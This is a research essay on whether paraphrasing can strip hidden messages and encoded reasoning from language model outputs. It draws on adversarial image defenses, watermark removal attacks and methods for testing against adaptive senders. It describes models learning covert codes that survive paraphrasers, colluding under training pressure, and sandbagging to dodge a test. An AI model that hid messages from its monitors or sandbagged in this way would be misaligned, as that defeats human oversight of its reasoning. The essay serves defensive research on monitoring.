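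In the attacks that Quiring and colleagues study, the attacker can query the detector after each change and continue until the mark is gone. But a defender who paraphrases usually has no decoder to query, and so has to rewrite the text without knowing whether it contained a message or whether any of the message is left.

Quiring and colleagues also used a watermarking defense against attackers who try to copy a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, by querying it online. In watermarking, this defense counts how many queries fall suspiciously close to the detector's decision boundary. The attack copied the whole tree on all five datasets when there was no defense, but the defense blocked attackers after they had copied at most a fifth. Attackers who hid their queries among random ones did better on most datasets, and those who had half the training data to use as cover could copy every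 tree in full. As with image transformations, the defense got weaker as the attacker learned more.

Examining a whole history could still be useful against hidden messages. A sender and receiver working out a code need many exchanges with feedback, and a monitor that checks each text separately would miss the pattern.

### Who moves last

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the developer freezes the model's weights before training a paraphraser against it. This order favors the defender. It applies when a developer deploys a finished model and can keep improving the paraphraser.

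Anwar and colleagues tested a small version of this. They trained a model to keep track of coin flips using "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They measured the steganographic gap, which is how much more useful a text is to a receiver who knows the code than to a comparable reader who doesn't. About 92% of the useful information in the model's reasoning was unavailable to the comparable reader. They then trained a smaller model to paraphrase the reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalizing it if the original model's answer changed. This paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap, while one trained only to preserve the answers didn't.

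The successful paraphraser made the code readable instead of removing it, which is enough if the aim is to let a monitor follow the reasoning. But Anwar and colleagues had planted the code themselves, and they had a trusted model of similar ability to use for comparison. A developer may have no trusted model comparable to a new frontier system. Zhou and May also found that a paraphraser that knew the sender's strategy could block much of the hidden communication that an ordinary paraphraser let through.

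The order is reversed if developers train a model with a fixed paraphraser in the loop. The sender then moves last, like an image attacker with full access to the defense. Developers might do this because, as the *Roadmap* explains, it pushes the model to reason in plain language. If the reasoning drifts into a private dialect, the paraphraser will distort it and the answers will get worse, which training penalizes. However, the *Roadmap* also cites an experiment in which two models learned to collude despite a paraphraser when the training pressure was strong enough.

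One of its proposed remedies is to have a frozen model write part of the reasoning. In the toy example, this fixes r, so the sender can exploit associations the frozen model already has but can't add new ones. However, the frozen part doesn't improve with training.

In repeated play, which includes long collaborations between agents and successive generations of models and paraphrasers, both sides keep adapting. Freezing a model's weights isn't enough to prevent this adaptation, because the model can still learn from what it reads in a conversation. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that models with fixed weights could learn to communicate covertly through a paraphraser that was present from the start, though less reliably than without one.

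In repeated play, paraphrasing has an advantage over image defenses, because changing the paraphraser may force both the sender and the receiver to relearn their code, while an attacker can respond to a new image transformation by recalculating a gradient. But the sender and receiver can learn from whether their joint task succeeded, while the developer may get no sign that a message got through. The *Roadmap* warns that fixing only the problems a monitor finds will select for those it misses, and paraphrasing could likewise select for codes it doesn't disturb.

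Computing resources may also matter. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) proved that every classification task in their framework allows at least one of three things: a secret watermark in the classifier, a defense against adversarial inputs, or a "transferable attack" that fools any defender with given resources. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if the attacker has T units of computation, about T² is enough to build a defense whenever one exists. The proof doesn't cover paraphrasing, but the rule would recommend giving the defender more computation than the attacker, whereas a trusted paraphraser is usually weaker than the sender.

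### Why the comparison might mislead

Image defenses failed because the classifiers behind them were brittle. To fully solve this, a transformation would have had to remove everything except the object's identity, which is as hard as classifying the image correctly. Separating meaning from wording is probably much easier than writing a good answer, as GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's math explanations suggested. If a paraphraser's output depends only on the meaning, an attacker can't recover a message hidden in the original wording, however they adapt.

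A defense that only partly works is also more useful for text than for images. An image classifier that an attacker can fool one time in ten is insecure for many purposes, but a paraphraser that lets through 2 bits per answer may still prevent encoded reasoning. For this reason, and because a code is hard to discover, a frozen model facing a good paraphraser seems to be in quite a different position from an attacker facing the image classifiers of 2018.

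### Why it might hold

Image quilting, which rebuilds an image from clean patches, is the image defense closest to a complete rewrite, since none of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier. It still failed against an informed attack because the attacker's pixels determined which patches the defense chose. Similarly, even if a paraphraser replaces every word, the original wording can still influence the new wording, separately from any message carried by the meaning.

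Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through an image defense, so a defender has to show that none exists. The early tests of paraphrasing tried only a handful of codes, so they don't show that paraphrasing stops the rest.

The parallel with image defenses is closest when developers include a fixed paraphraser in training, or when a sender can spread a short message over many texts. It is weakest for encoded reasoning in a frozen model, where the sender needs to convey information quickly and the developer can still change the defense.

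## What does the removal of text watermarks show?

AI developers sometimes watermark a model's text by hiding a statistical pattern in its choice of words, which lets them recognize text their own model wrote. Students, spammers and others who want to avoid detection can try to remove the pattern by paraphrasing. As with image watermarks, the attacker is the one removing the hidden signal. A paraphraser's success is therefore some evidence that paraphrasing can work as a defense against hidden messages, especially when the designers built the watermark to survive paraphrasing.

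### A pattern in the choice of words

The best-known text watermark is KGW, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), a formula uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model adds a bonus δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. If a green token and a red token are equally likely, a bonus of 2 raises the green token's share from 50% to 88%. When only one token fits, the bonus has almost no effect.

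Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If green lists cover a fraction γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The detector works out how many standard deviations the actual count G is above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024) gives the example of a watermarked passage about *Don Quixote* with 163 green tokens and 36 red ones. If half the vocabulary is green, the passage has a z-score of 9.0. An ordinary language model's paraphrase had 125 green and 69 red tokens, for a z-score of 4.0, still well above the 2.3 that a detector needs for a 1% false-positive rate. A paraphrase by a model trained to remove watermarks had 81 green and 78 red tokens, for a z-score of 0.2, which is typical of unmarked text.

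The ordinary paraphrase kept part of the pattern because it left some phrases unchanged. Each token's list depends on the token before it, so the pattern remains wherever the paraphrase keeps two neighboring tokens together.

Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that paraphrasing text with DIPPER, a model with 11 billion parameters, could evade detectors of AI-generated text. As a defense, they proposed that developers keep a record of their models' outputs and look up suspicious text in it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues studied how reliable watermarks were under such attacks. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues say these early attacks had mixed success, because paraphrases often left some strings of words intact or made the text worse.

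A detector can use those leftovers if it has more text. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows only with its square root. In the *Don Quixote* example, the ordinary paraphrase cut the excess from about 64 tokens to 28, so a detector would need about five times as much text to make up for the loss.

### Tying the pattern to meaning

Later designers tried to make the lists survive rewording. In SIR, a 2024 method that *OpenStamp* (2026) uses for comparison, the green list depends on the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase tends to produce a similar list. The method is still vulnerable to changes in sentence order. *AliMark* (2026) distinguishes paraphrasers that work sentence by sentence from those that rewrite a whole text and may restructure it. *SAMark* (2026) addresses the second kind by making the pattern in each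 unit of text depend only on that unit's meaning. It reports high detection rates under paragraph-level paraphrasing that largely defeats earlier methods.

Tying the watermark to the text's meaning also helps against lighter edits. In *PASA* (2026), a small language model edited watermarked texts. The detector then recognized 93% of the texts with a meaning-based watermark and 74% of those with KGW, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

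*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests three kinds of watermark that a model adds by following instructions in its prompt. It measures detection by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before any attack, AUC was at least 0.99 for all three. After three successive paraphrases, it was between 0.80 and 0.87. Summarizing the text and expanding it again did not always weaken detection more than paraphrasing did. It reduced AUC to 0.60 for one kind but left it at 0.89 for another, slightly higher than after the three paraphrases.

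Other recent watermarks do worse, including the one in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which ties its pattern to how a model routes tokens internally. Paraphrasing by a small model from another family cut detection to 35% on one model and 57% on another. The paraphrases kept much of the content. On a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated texts) to 1 (identical texts), they scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

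### Paraphrasers trained against a known watermark

Diaa and colleagues' attacker knows how the watermark works but doesn't have the key, any marked text or access to the detector. The attacker marks practice texts with made-up keys, then trains a paraphraser to produce rewrites that lose the mark but keep their quality. The trained paraphrasers evaded detection at least 96% of the time against each of four watermarks. Training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. On text from a 70-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter paraphraser without this training evaded detection 62% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 86% of the time, while swapping words or synonyms worked less than 20% of the time.

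The trained paraphrasers had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller ones evaded detection about as often as the larger ones but wrote worse text. This is encouraging for trusted paraphrasers because it suggests that a much weaker model can remove a pattern in the wording, though with a loss of quality.

A developer worried about hidden messages usually won't know the code, so it also matters whether a paraphraser trained against some codes works against others. When Diaa and colleagues tested each paraphraser on watermarks it hadn't trained against, it succeeded at least 94% of the time on text from a 13-billion-parameter model. However, they point out that all four watermarks work at the level of tokens, which may be why the training transferred, so the result is weak evidence about codes carried in the meaning of a text.

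An attacker who has the detector doesn't need to train. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the attacker generated eight rewrites of each text and kept the one with the lowest watermark score. This reduced detection to 0% for a version of KGW and 3% for a newer method. For a model's private code, the closest substitute for a detector is a set of practice codes, which help only to the extent that the real code resembles them.

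Removal also tends to damage the text. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that every successful attack it tested cost something in meaning, readability or grammar.

### A proof that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without making the text worse. The proof gives the attacker two tools. The first is a quality oracle, which grades any response y to a prompt x with a number Q(x, y) between 0 and 1. The second is a perturbation oracle P, which makes a random change to a response, such as replacing a few words. P may often make the response worse, as long as it has at least some fixed chance ε_pert of not doing so:

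Pr[Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ ε_pert.

The attacker starts with the watermarked text, asks for a change, keeps it if the new text is at least as good as the original, and repeats. This is a random walk over acceptable texts. The third assumption is that the walk mixes, meaning that it can get from any acceptable text to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. After enough steps, a number called the mixing time, the probability of ending at any particular text hardly depends on where the walk started.

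Suppose an answer has ten places where either of two words would work equally well. At each step, the attacker picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose its word. It takes about 29 steps, on average, to pick every place at least once, and all 1,024 versions are then equally likely whatever the original was. If half the proposed changes fail the quality check, it takes about 59 steps.

Once the text no longer depends on the key, the detector will flag it no more often than it flags unwatermarked text. If the false-positive rate is ε_pos, the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, or about 45% when the false-positive rate is 10%. The number of changes needed is proportional to the mixing time divided by ε_pert. The division by two comes from assuming that the walk mixes only among texts of at least median quality. If it also mixes among nearly all the lower-quality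 texts, the success rate approaches 90%.

The theorem would favor a paraphrasing defender. The attack requires neither the key nor any knowledge of the code, and the attacker, like a trusted paraphraser, can be weaker than the model that wrote the text. A walk that mixes completely also removes more than a watermark, because the final text retains almost no information about the original, whether the message was one bit or a thousand.

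Even a perfect paraphraser preserves messages in the meaning, but the walk can remove them because it preserves quality and not necessarily meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, Zhang and colleagues' attacker can accept a different essay that would get the same grade. A defender could likewise replace each loan summary in Anwar and colleagues' experiment with another accurate summary that emphasizes different facts. This would be harder with a frontier model's reasoning on a difficult problem, because the developer wants that particular line of reasoning and a weaker judge may be unable to tell whether a different one is as good.

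Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news stories from Llama 2 7B with three watermarks. A small model replaced short spans of text, and a separate model trained on human preferences did most of the quality checking. Average z-scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. GPT-4, which did no checking during the attack, preferred the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the small model wrote stories by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked ones every time, so the quality checking was the main reason the attacked text stayed good.

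### Do the assumptions hold?

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both mixing and quality judgment. To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, ran a random walk from one of them, and asked a language model which one the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. The walks ranged from 100 steps, when each step edited the whole document, to 1,000, when each step edited a single word. Llama 3.1 70B identified the origin in all but 53 of 4,555 trials, and stronger models identified it in those 53.

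The walks clearly hadn't mixed, but a walk can remove a watermark without mixing. Two stories remain easy to tell apart by their plots long after every sentence has changed. In the same study, some walks removed the watermark even though their origins were still identifiable. The result is worse for a defender who wants to erase a message carried in the meaning, because the choice between the two starting texts is one bit, and that bit survived every time.

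To evaluate quality oracles, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human judgments of 795 edited texts and compared automated judges with them. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A judge that wrongly approves a harmful edit at one step in 20 will let in about seven over a 150-step walk.

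Harel-Canada and colleagues then ran the full attack on three watermarks, using seven kinds of edit and a cheaper judge. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average. Human reviewers judged about 60% of the successfully attacked texts they read worse than the originals, which lowered the estimated success rate to about 10%. Results varied widely with the watermark and the kind of edit. Paraphrasing one sentence at a time removed SIR's watermark in 75% of cases, or 49% after human review, while editing single words never removed the most robust watermark. The human review was small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and edit.

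Diaa and colleagues got 96% where these attacks got 26% because their paraphrasers were trained specifically to remove watermarks, while the random walks used generic edits. The quality checks may also explain some of the gap. Diaa and colleagues relied mainly on a language model to judge quality, and human reviewers in the other study rejected more than half of what an automated judge had approved. Human review might therefore lower the 96% too, though nobody appears to have checked.

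It may also be impossible to turn some good texts into others through small edits without producing bad texts along the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*, where the stories in between would make little sense and a strict judge would reject them. The same could be true of two valid proofs of a theorem. Larger edits might avoid the bad intermediate texts, but they are also more likely to introduce errors.

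### Messages designed to survive

In *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025), the sender is a citizen of an authoritarian state and the warden is a government that can read and rewrite every message. The government doesn't want to provoke a backlash by changing what people say, so its rewrites have limits. Perry and colleagues define two kinds of robustness, according to what the limit is:

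- Weak robustness covers any change that leaves at least a fraction ε of the text's strings of k consecutive tokens intact.
- Strong robustness covers any rewrite x′ that stays close to the original x in meaning. Formally, distance(E(x), E(x′)) ≤ δ, where E(x) is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and δ is now the largest permitted distance.

In both cases, a scheme is robust if no efficient warden who stays within the limit has more than a negligible chance of making the receiver decode the wrong message. Despite the names, neither definition implies the other. Adding "not" to a sentence leaves most strings of words intact but reverses the meaning.

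For weak robustness, Perry and colleagues prove that the chance of failure for an ℓ-bit message is at most ℓ(ν + η(ε)), where ν is negligible and η(ε) shrinks toward zero as the share of intact strings approaches 100%. The guarantee therefore covers light editing but offers little assurance against a full paraphrase. In tests on 12 texts, each hiding 3 bits, this scheme withstood paraphrasing of about 5% of the text, but its performance declined quickly beyond that.

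Their other scheme hides the message in the text's meaning. Its guarantee relies on a function of the embedding giving the same output for any two texts within the permitted distance. The two functions they built did so for 88% and 92% of messages and their paraphrases in one test, and for 77% and 84% in a test with longer messages. The scheme therefore needs error correction. With error correction, all 20 test texts kept their hidden 3-bit messages when a model paraphrased up to half of the blocks carrying them. The tests didn't cover paraphrasing all of the text, as a paraphrasing defense would.

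This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because their attacker may replace one good essay with another, while the government in Perry and colleagues' paper has to preserve what the citizen said. An AI developer could be in either position, depending on how much of the original meaning the reader needs.

Perry and colleagues' proofs that the messages are undetectable assume that pseudorandom functions exist. These functions use a secret key, and their outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key and has only polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length). In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). Pseudorandom functions could still exist, because an algorithm can be faster than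 exponential and still take far longer than polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would break every pseudorandom function, but whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. The assumption therefore still stands, although some schemes may need longer keys. If it failed, wardens could detect the messages. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on any assumption of this kind.

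### One bit or many

A watermark detector only has to determine whether a text is watermarked, and it can use hundreds of tokens to do so. A watermark can therefore remain detectable after paraphrasing but be nearly useless for sending messages. The prompted watermarks scored an AUC of about 0.85 after three paraphrases. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, it can be right about 77% of the time, and at that accuracy each response would convey only about 0.2 bits.

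Sending more bits takes more text or a stronger signal. By Perry and colleagues' formula for their word-based scheme, sending one bit with 95% reliability takes about 500 tokens when the signal is mild. Three bits take about 7,900 tokens and 30 bits about 1.4 million, because the length needed grows with the square of the number of bits, and even faster when the whole message must be correct.

Other schemes are much more efficient. Xu and colleagues tested watermarks that carry a message, such as a user's identity, in 500 tokens. With a mild signal, the four methods they tested at every message length decoded at least 99% of the bits in 8-bit messages but only 81–87% in 64-bit ones. Even small error rates matter when a receiver needs the whole message. In one test, a method decoded 97% of bits correctly but recovered only 26% of messages in full.

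Xu and colleagues also tried a paraphraser trained against KGW-style watermarks, which reduced per-bit accuracy to between 53% and 60%. If the errors are independent, 60% accuracy leaves about 0.03 bits of information per message bit, so a 32-bit message would convey less than one bit in 500 tokens. This is good evidence that paraphrasing can stop fast communication, such as encoded reasoning, when the code is in the choice of tokens and is of a type the paraphraser has trained on.

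The removal of text watermarks is less informative about other hidden messages. Watermark designers have to leave the content of an answer alone, whereas a model sending a message can choose examples and arguments that suit its code. The designers also finalized their watermarks before anyone trained a paraphraser against them, while a model that trains with a paraphraser could keep adapting to it.

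Removing a watermark also requires less than stopping a slow leak of hidden information across many texts, because the remover can stop as soon as each text falls below the detection threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on KGW, the average z-score ended at 1.63, just under the 1.645 that corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate. A receiver who pooled ten such texts would have a combined z-score of about 5, far above that threshold. To stop a slow leak, a developer would need to measure how much of the signal remains across many texts, even if each would pass as clean.

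## How should paraphrasing be tested against an adversary that adapts?

A test needs a claim that the result could contradict, and "paraphrasing removes hidden messages" isn't specific enough. The claim is trivially false if the sender may write anything, and nobody can check it if the sender's limits are unstated. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes the same point about image defenses and recommends stating the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities before testing.

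### A claim that one experiment could refute

For a paraphraser, a testable claim might be:

> On explanations of math problems, no sender and receiver can pass more than 3 bits per kilobyte of delivered text without lowering the quality score by more than 1 percentage point, even if they know how the paraphraser works and practice with it for up to 100,000 attempts.

Roger and Greenblatt's headline figure is a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte. Whether that is low enough depends on the threat, since it leaves little room for encoded reasoning, but at that rate 57 explanations of 750 bytes each could together carry a 128-bit encryption key. The limit applies to the delivered text because the receiver reads the paraphrase, not the original. A paraphraser that halves the length of every answer can double the bits per kilobyte without letting any more information through, so testers should also report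 bits per answer.

The sender may write worse answers to hide a message, and the claim limits that loss of quality. The paraphraser may also damage answers that hide nothing, so testers need to run it on those too. Dimgba and Williams (2026) point out in *STEGOGUARD-LM* that a high score for similarity of meaning doesn't show that every fact and instruction is intact.

The adversary should know everything about the paraphraser except what the developer can realistically keep secret. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a legitimate secret is easy to replace if it leaks, and an adversary can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random choices in each rewrite meet both conditions. But an adversary could extract a private instruction to write in a certain style, because the style is visible in every paraphrase.

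The number of attempts is the hardest part of the claim to set. In the earlier toy example of a code found by trial and error, it took about a million attempts to notice any gain with a paraphraser in place, so a test that stopped at 100,000 would have found nothing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes the lack of a rigorous way to compare the training pressure in a test with the pressure in a model's real training as an open problem. Testers can at least run several budgets, say 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, and plot the bits recovered. If the curve is still rising at the end, the result is weak evidence of what a sender with more time could achieve.

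The claim also has to cover the whole system that the developer will run, because testing the rewriter alone can greatly overstate the system's protection. Dimgba and Williams tested a rewriter on 104 answers with messages hidden in their choice of synonyms. When it rewrote every answer, it prevented full recovery of 103 messages. When it rewrote only the answers flagged by a detector set to limit false alarms, it prevented full recovery of only one. A more sensitive setting protected more answers but also altered 35 of 104 clean ones.

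### Five warning signs

Testers also need to know whether their adversary was competent, since an attack can fail because the defense works or because the attack itself is broken. Failed attacks on image defenses were usually broken. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a broken attack, most of which have a fairly direct counterpart for paraphrasing.

| Warning sign with images | Counterpart with paraphrasing |
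|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps | A sender and receiver recover fewer bits after more practice |
| An attacker who can't see inside the classifier beats one who can | An adversary who doesn't know how the paraphraser works recovers more bits than one who does |
| An attack with no distortion limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | Recovery is well short of complete with the paraphraser off, or with no limit on quality |
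| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | A code chosen at random gets more bits through than one found by training |
| A looser distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate | A looser quality limit doesn't raise the number of bits recovered |

The first two signs have the same logic. An adversary with more practice or knowledge could always do what the weaker one did, so if it does worse, something went wrong in the search. The same is true if an adversary does worse under a looser quality limit, since every answer that met the strict limit also meets the loose one.

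The third row has two versions for text. With the paraphraser off, nothing disturbs the message, so nearly all of it should arrive. Dimgba and Williams tested only messages that decoded perfectly before the defense ran, so that they wouldn't credit the defense with the encoder's failures. Only 104 of their 160 original answers could carry all three kinds of message in the study, so the results describe answers that suit hidden messages. With the paraphraser on and no limit on quality, the sender could ignore the question and state the message openly, and a paraphraser that preserves meaning would have to keep it. If the receiver still gets nothing, either the decoder is faulty or the paraphraser is destroying content that ordinary readers need.

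Random sampling carries over least well from image attacks to paraphrasing. An image attacker can try 100,000 random points close to a picture, but there are so many possible codes for hiding a message that testing a random sample of them is informative only if one survives paraphrasing.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not catch every case, but other researchers began to use them as a checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that did this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They then tested a defense that showed none of the signs. The defense adds random noise inside the classifier and learns during training how much to add.

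On 100 classes of ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, an adversarially trained classifier under a standard attack was right 51% of the time without the noise and 61% of the time with one version of it. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 45%, lower than without it. They recommend adding this averaged attack to the checklist but warn that even the longer list may miss some cases.

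Any of the five warning signs shows that a test is faulty, but their absence doesn't show that the defense works. This matters more for text, where the most likely fault is that training never finds a code. A sender could learn to communicate with the paraphraser off, stop improving once it is on, and still pass every check in the table, even if a good code existed. One way to look for this fault is to teach the sender and receiver a code known to survive paraphrasing at a certain rate, remove their knowledge of it, and see whether they can find it again, or find one as good, within the budget. If they can't, the test is too weak to support a claim about that rate.

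### What a decoder's failure shows

Suppose the claim allows 3 bits per kilobyte and the best decoder in the test recovers 1. The claim could still be false. Write M for the message, A′ for the paraphrased answer, M̂ for what the decoder recovers and C for the capacity per answer. Then

I(M; M̂) ≤ I(M; A′) ≤ C.

The first inequality holds because the decoder works only from A′, so it can't extract more information about the message than A′ contains. The second holds because C is the most that any sender could achieve, and the test used one particular sender. Any decoder's result is therefore only a lower bound on capacity, and a decoder's failure doesn't show that capacity is low.

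Dineen and colleagues use a measure that separates an empty message from an unskilled receiver. For K equally likely secrets, the best accuracy that any receiver could achieve is

V = (1/K) Σₘ maxₛ q(m | s),

where q(m | s) is the probability that a sender with secret s writes message m. For each possible message, an ideal receiver picks the secret most likely to have produced it. Suppose there are four secrets and four phrasings, and each secret leads to its own phrasing 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. Then V is 70%. A receiver who hasn't learned the code will be right 25% of the time, the same as guessing, and a test that reported only the receiver's score would conclude that the messages were empty.

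To measure a paraphraser this way, testers would use the probabilities of the paraphrased texts. Nobody can list every possible paraphrase of an answer, so they would have to train several kinds of decoder on paraphrased text and score them on answers that none of them has seen. This gives another lower bound, but a better one than a decoder trained on the original texts would give. The loan experiment with six planted codes used a decoder trained on the originals.

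The choice of score matters too. Dimgba and Williams report complete recovery, the share of correct bits and the number of bits the decoder returned as separate figures. The number of bits returned is easy to misread as a leak, because a decoder can return a full-length message that is no more accurate than random guesses. Complete recovery can understate a leak, because a receiver who gets most of a message may have learned a great deal.

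Even an accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed. In Shportko's test, each sentence hid its 3 bits by evoking one of eight colors. The earlier estimate of 0.7 bits per sentence after paraphrasing assumes that all seven wrong colors were equally likely, but the errors leaned strongly toward black. In the extreme case where every error came out as black, any other color would be certain to be right, and the same accuracy would correspond to about 1.3 bits per sentence. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the full table of which message turned into which.

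A small test can miss a slow leak. Suppose a paraphrased answer lets the receiver guess one bit correctly 52% of the time. In a test with 250 answers, roughly the number Roger and Greenblatt had in each dataset, chance alone typically moves the result by about 3 points, so a 2-point advantage would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it reliably takes around 4,000 answers. But a receiver who collects 1,000 answers that all carry the same bit can read it correctly about 90% of the time. If the threat is a leak over many texts, the test should therefore give the receiver many texts at once and measure how quickly accuracy improves as texts are added.

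A random sample of practical size is unlikely to find a code that a model uses only rarely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An adversary who deliberately looks for it has a better chance, which is one reason to test against adversaries even when nobody expects an attack.

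### Measuring a message that nobody knows

An experimenter can count recovered bits only if they know what the message was. With a real model's reasoning, nobody knows whether there is a hidden message or what it would contain. Anwar and colleagues instead propose measuring how much a text helps different readers.

They start with a task that has a known right answer, such as predicting the result of a series of coin flips. The receiver, who may know a code, does the task with and without the text, and the improvement is I_rec. A comparison reader of similar ability, who doesn't know the code, does the same, and its improvement is I_sen. The steganographic gap is the difference:

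Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives a normalized version, the share of the text's usefulness that is out of the comparison reader's reach:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

In one of their coin-flip tests, the text raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of the comparison reader, a model that had learned two of the receiver's four code words, by 37 points. The gap was 15 points, and the normalized gap was 1 − 37/52, or about 29%. The 92% figure given earlier is the normalized gap between the same receiver and a reader that knew none of the code words.

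The gap therefore depends on both the text and the reader. If the comparison reader is less capable than the receiver, a gap can appear even when nothing is hidden. In one loan experiment case, the comparison reader scored 48% on summaries with a code in their headings, mostly because the summaries' style was unfamiliar. When Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, it scored 65%, and the gap shrank from 52 points to 35. Letting readers think for longer also narrowed the gap in the coin-flip tests. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several readers of different ability, since a gap that persists with highly capable readers is better evidence of a code.

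The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some reasoning with a simple letter cipher but left the numbers unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original question, because the numbers were enough, but it rose sharply when the task was to say whether the reasoning contained a remark about being tested. An auditor who used only the first task would have judged the text readable. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of tasks based on specific threats, but this would still miss a message about something the tasks don't cover, or one that the receiver acts on only after the test.

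When testing a paraphraser, measuring the gap between the two readers has an advantage over measuring the receiver's accuracy. If the paraphraser damages the ordinary content, both readers do worse, so some of the damage cancels out. Anwar and colleagues measured the gap before and after their more aggressive paraphrase. It rose from 28 points to 30 for one code in the meaning, which suggests that the code survived intact, and fell from 28 to −32 for one code in the wording.

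A gap of −32 means that the receiver, which hadn't practiced on paraphrased text, was still using a code that no longer worked as before. A receiver who is otherwise as capable as the comparison reader can always ignore the code and read the text the ordinary way, so the gap can't be less than zero if both readers do as well as they can. The negative figure therefore doesn't show that paraphrasing thoroughly destroyed the code.

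Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that prompting a model may not bring out its best performance. An underperforming comparison reader makes the gap too large and raises a false alarm, while an underperforming receiver makes it too small and lets a code go undetected. A receiver that knew about the test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anwar and colleagues argue that sandbagging would be harder here than in most tests, because a receiver that ignored the text would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to match the comparison reader's level, which the testers can keep secret.

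A gap can't confirm a limit in bits per kilobyte, though, because one hidden bit that settles a decision can produce a large gap, while a long message that is irrelevant to the task produces none. A developer would need to measure the gap to look for codes in a real model, and to plant random messages to estimate how many bits could get through.

### Changing the paraphraser after training

The *Roadmap* suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying the model with a "maximally different one", and this setup can also serve as a test.

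Using a second paraphraser that the model wasn't trained with could work as a defense if the two paraphrasers leave different wording choices unchanged. Suppose each leaves one choice in ten unchanged and randomizes the rest. A model trained with the first can learn to put its code in the tenth that survives. If the second paraphraser's unchanged choices are unrelated to the first's, it will preserve only a tenth of the choices that carry the code, and the code will lose about 90% of its capacity. If both leave the same choices unchanged, the code will lose no capacity.

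The paraphrasers therefore need to differ in what they leave unchanged, not in developer or parameter count. Language models trained on much the same text may share habits, such as keeping lists in their original order. Testers could check for shared habits by running both paraphrasers on the same planted codes. Using several unseen paraphrasers and reporting the worst result would also be safer than switching paraphrasers only once.

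If testers know the message and recovery collapses after the switch, they can conclude that the code depended on the first paraphraser. If they don't know the message, they have to rely on the model's score, which could also drop just because the new style is unfamiliar. Making the same switch with a model trained without any paraphraser would give some idea of how much the new style alone lowers the score.

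An unchanged score after the switch would show that the model doesn't depend on a code that only the first paraphraser preserves. It wouldn't rule out a code in the meaning, or in wording that both paraphrasers leave unchanged. The result would also apply only at the time of the switch, because a model that keeps learning, or two agents that exchange messages for long enough, can adapt to the second paraphraser too. The developer would then need a third, and finding another very different paraphraser is much harder than changing a random seed.

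In the closest existing experiment, Zhou and May replaced one paraphraser with another and found that message recovery changed considerably, rising in some cases and falling in others. They hadn't trained the sender against either paraphraser, so the results show only that paraphrasers differ.

### Adaptive results so far

Dineen and colleagues found that agents can learn to communicate through a paraphraser, but they tested this in only three games. On the defender's side, Zhou and May found that a paraphraser removes far more of a message when told what carries it, but their evidence covers one kind of hidden message on one set of questions.

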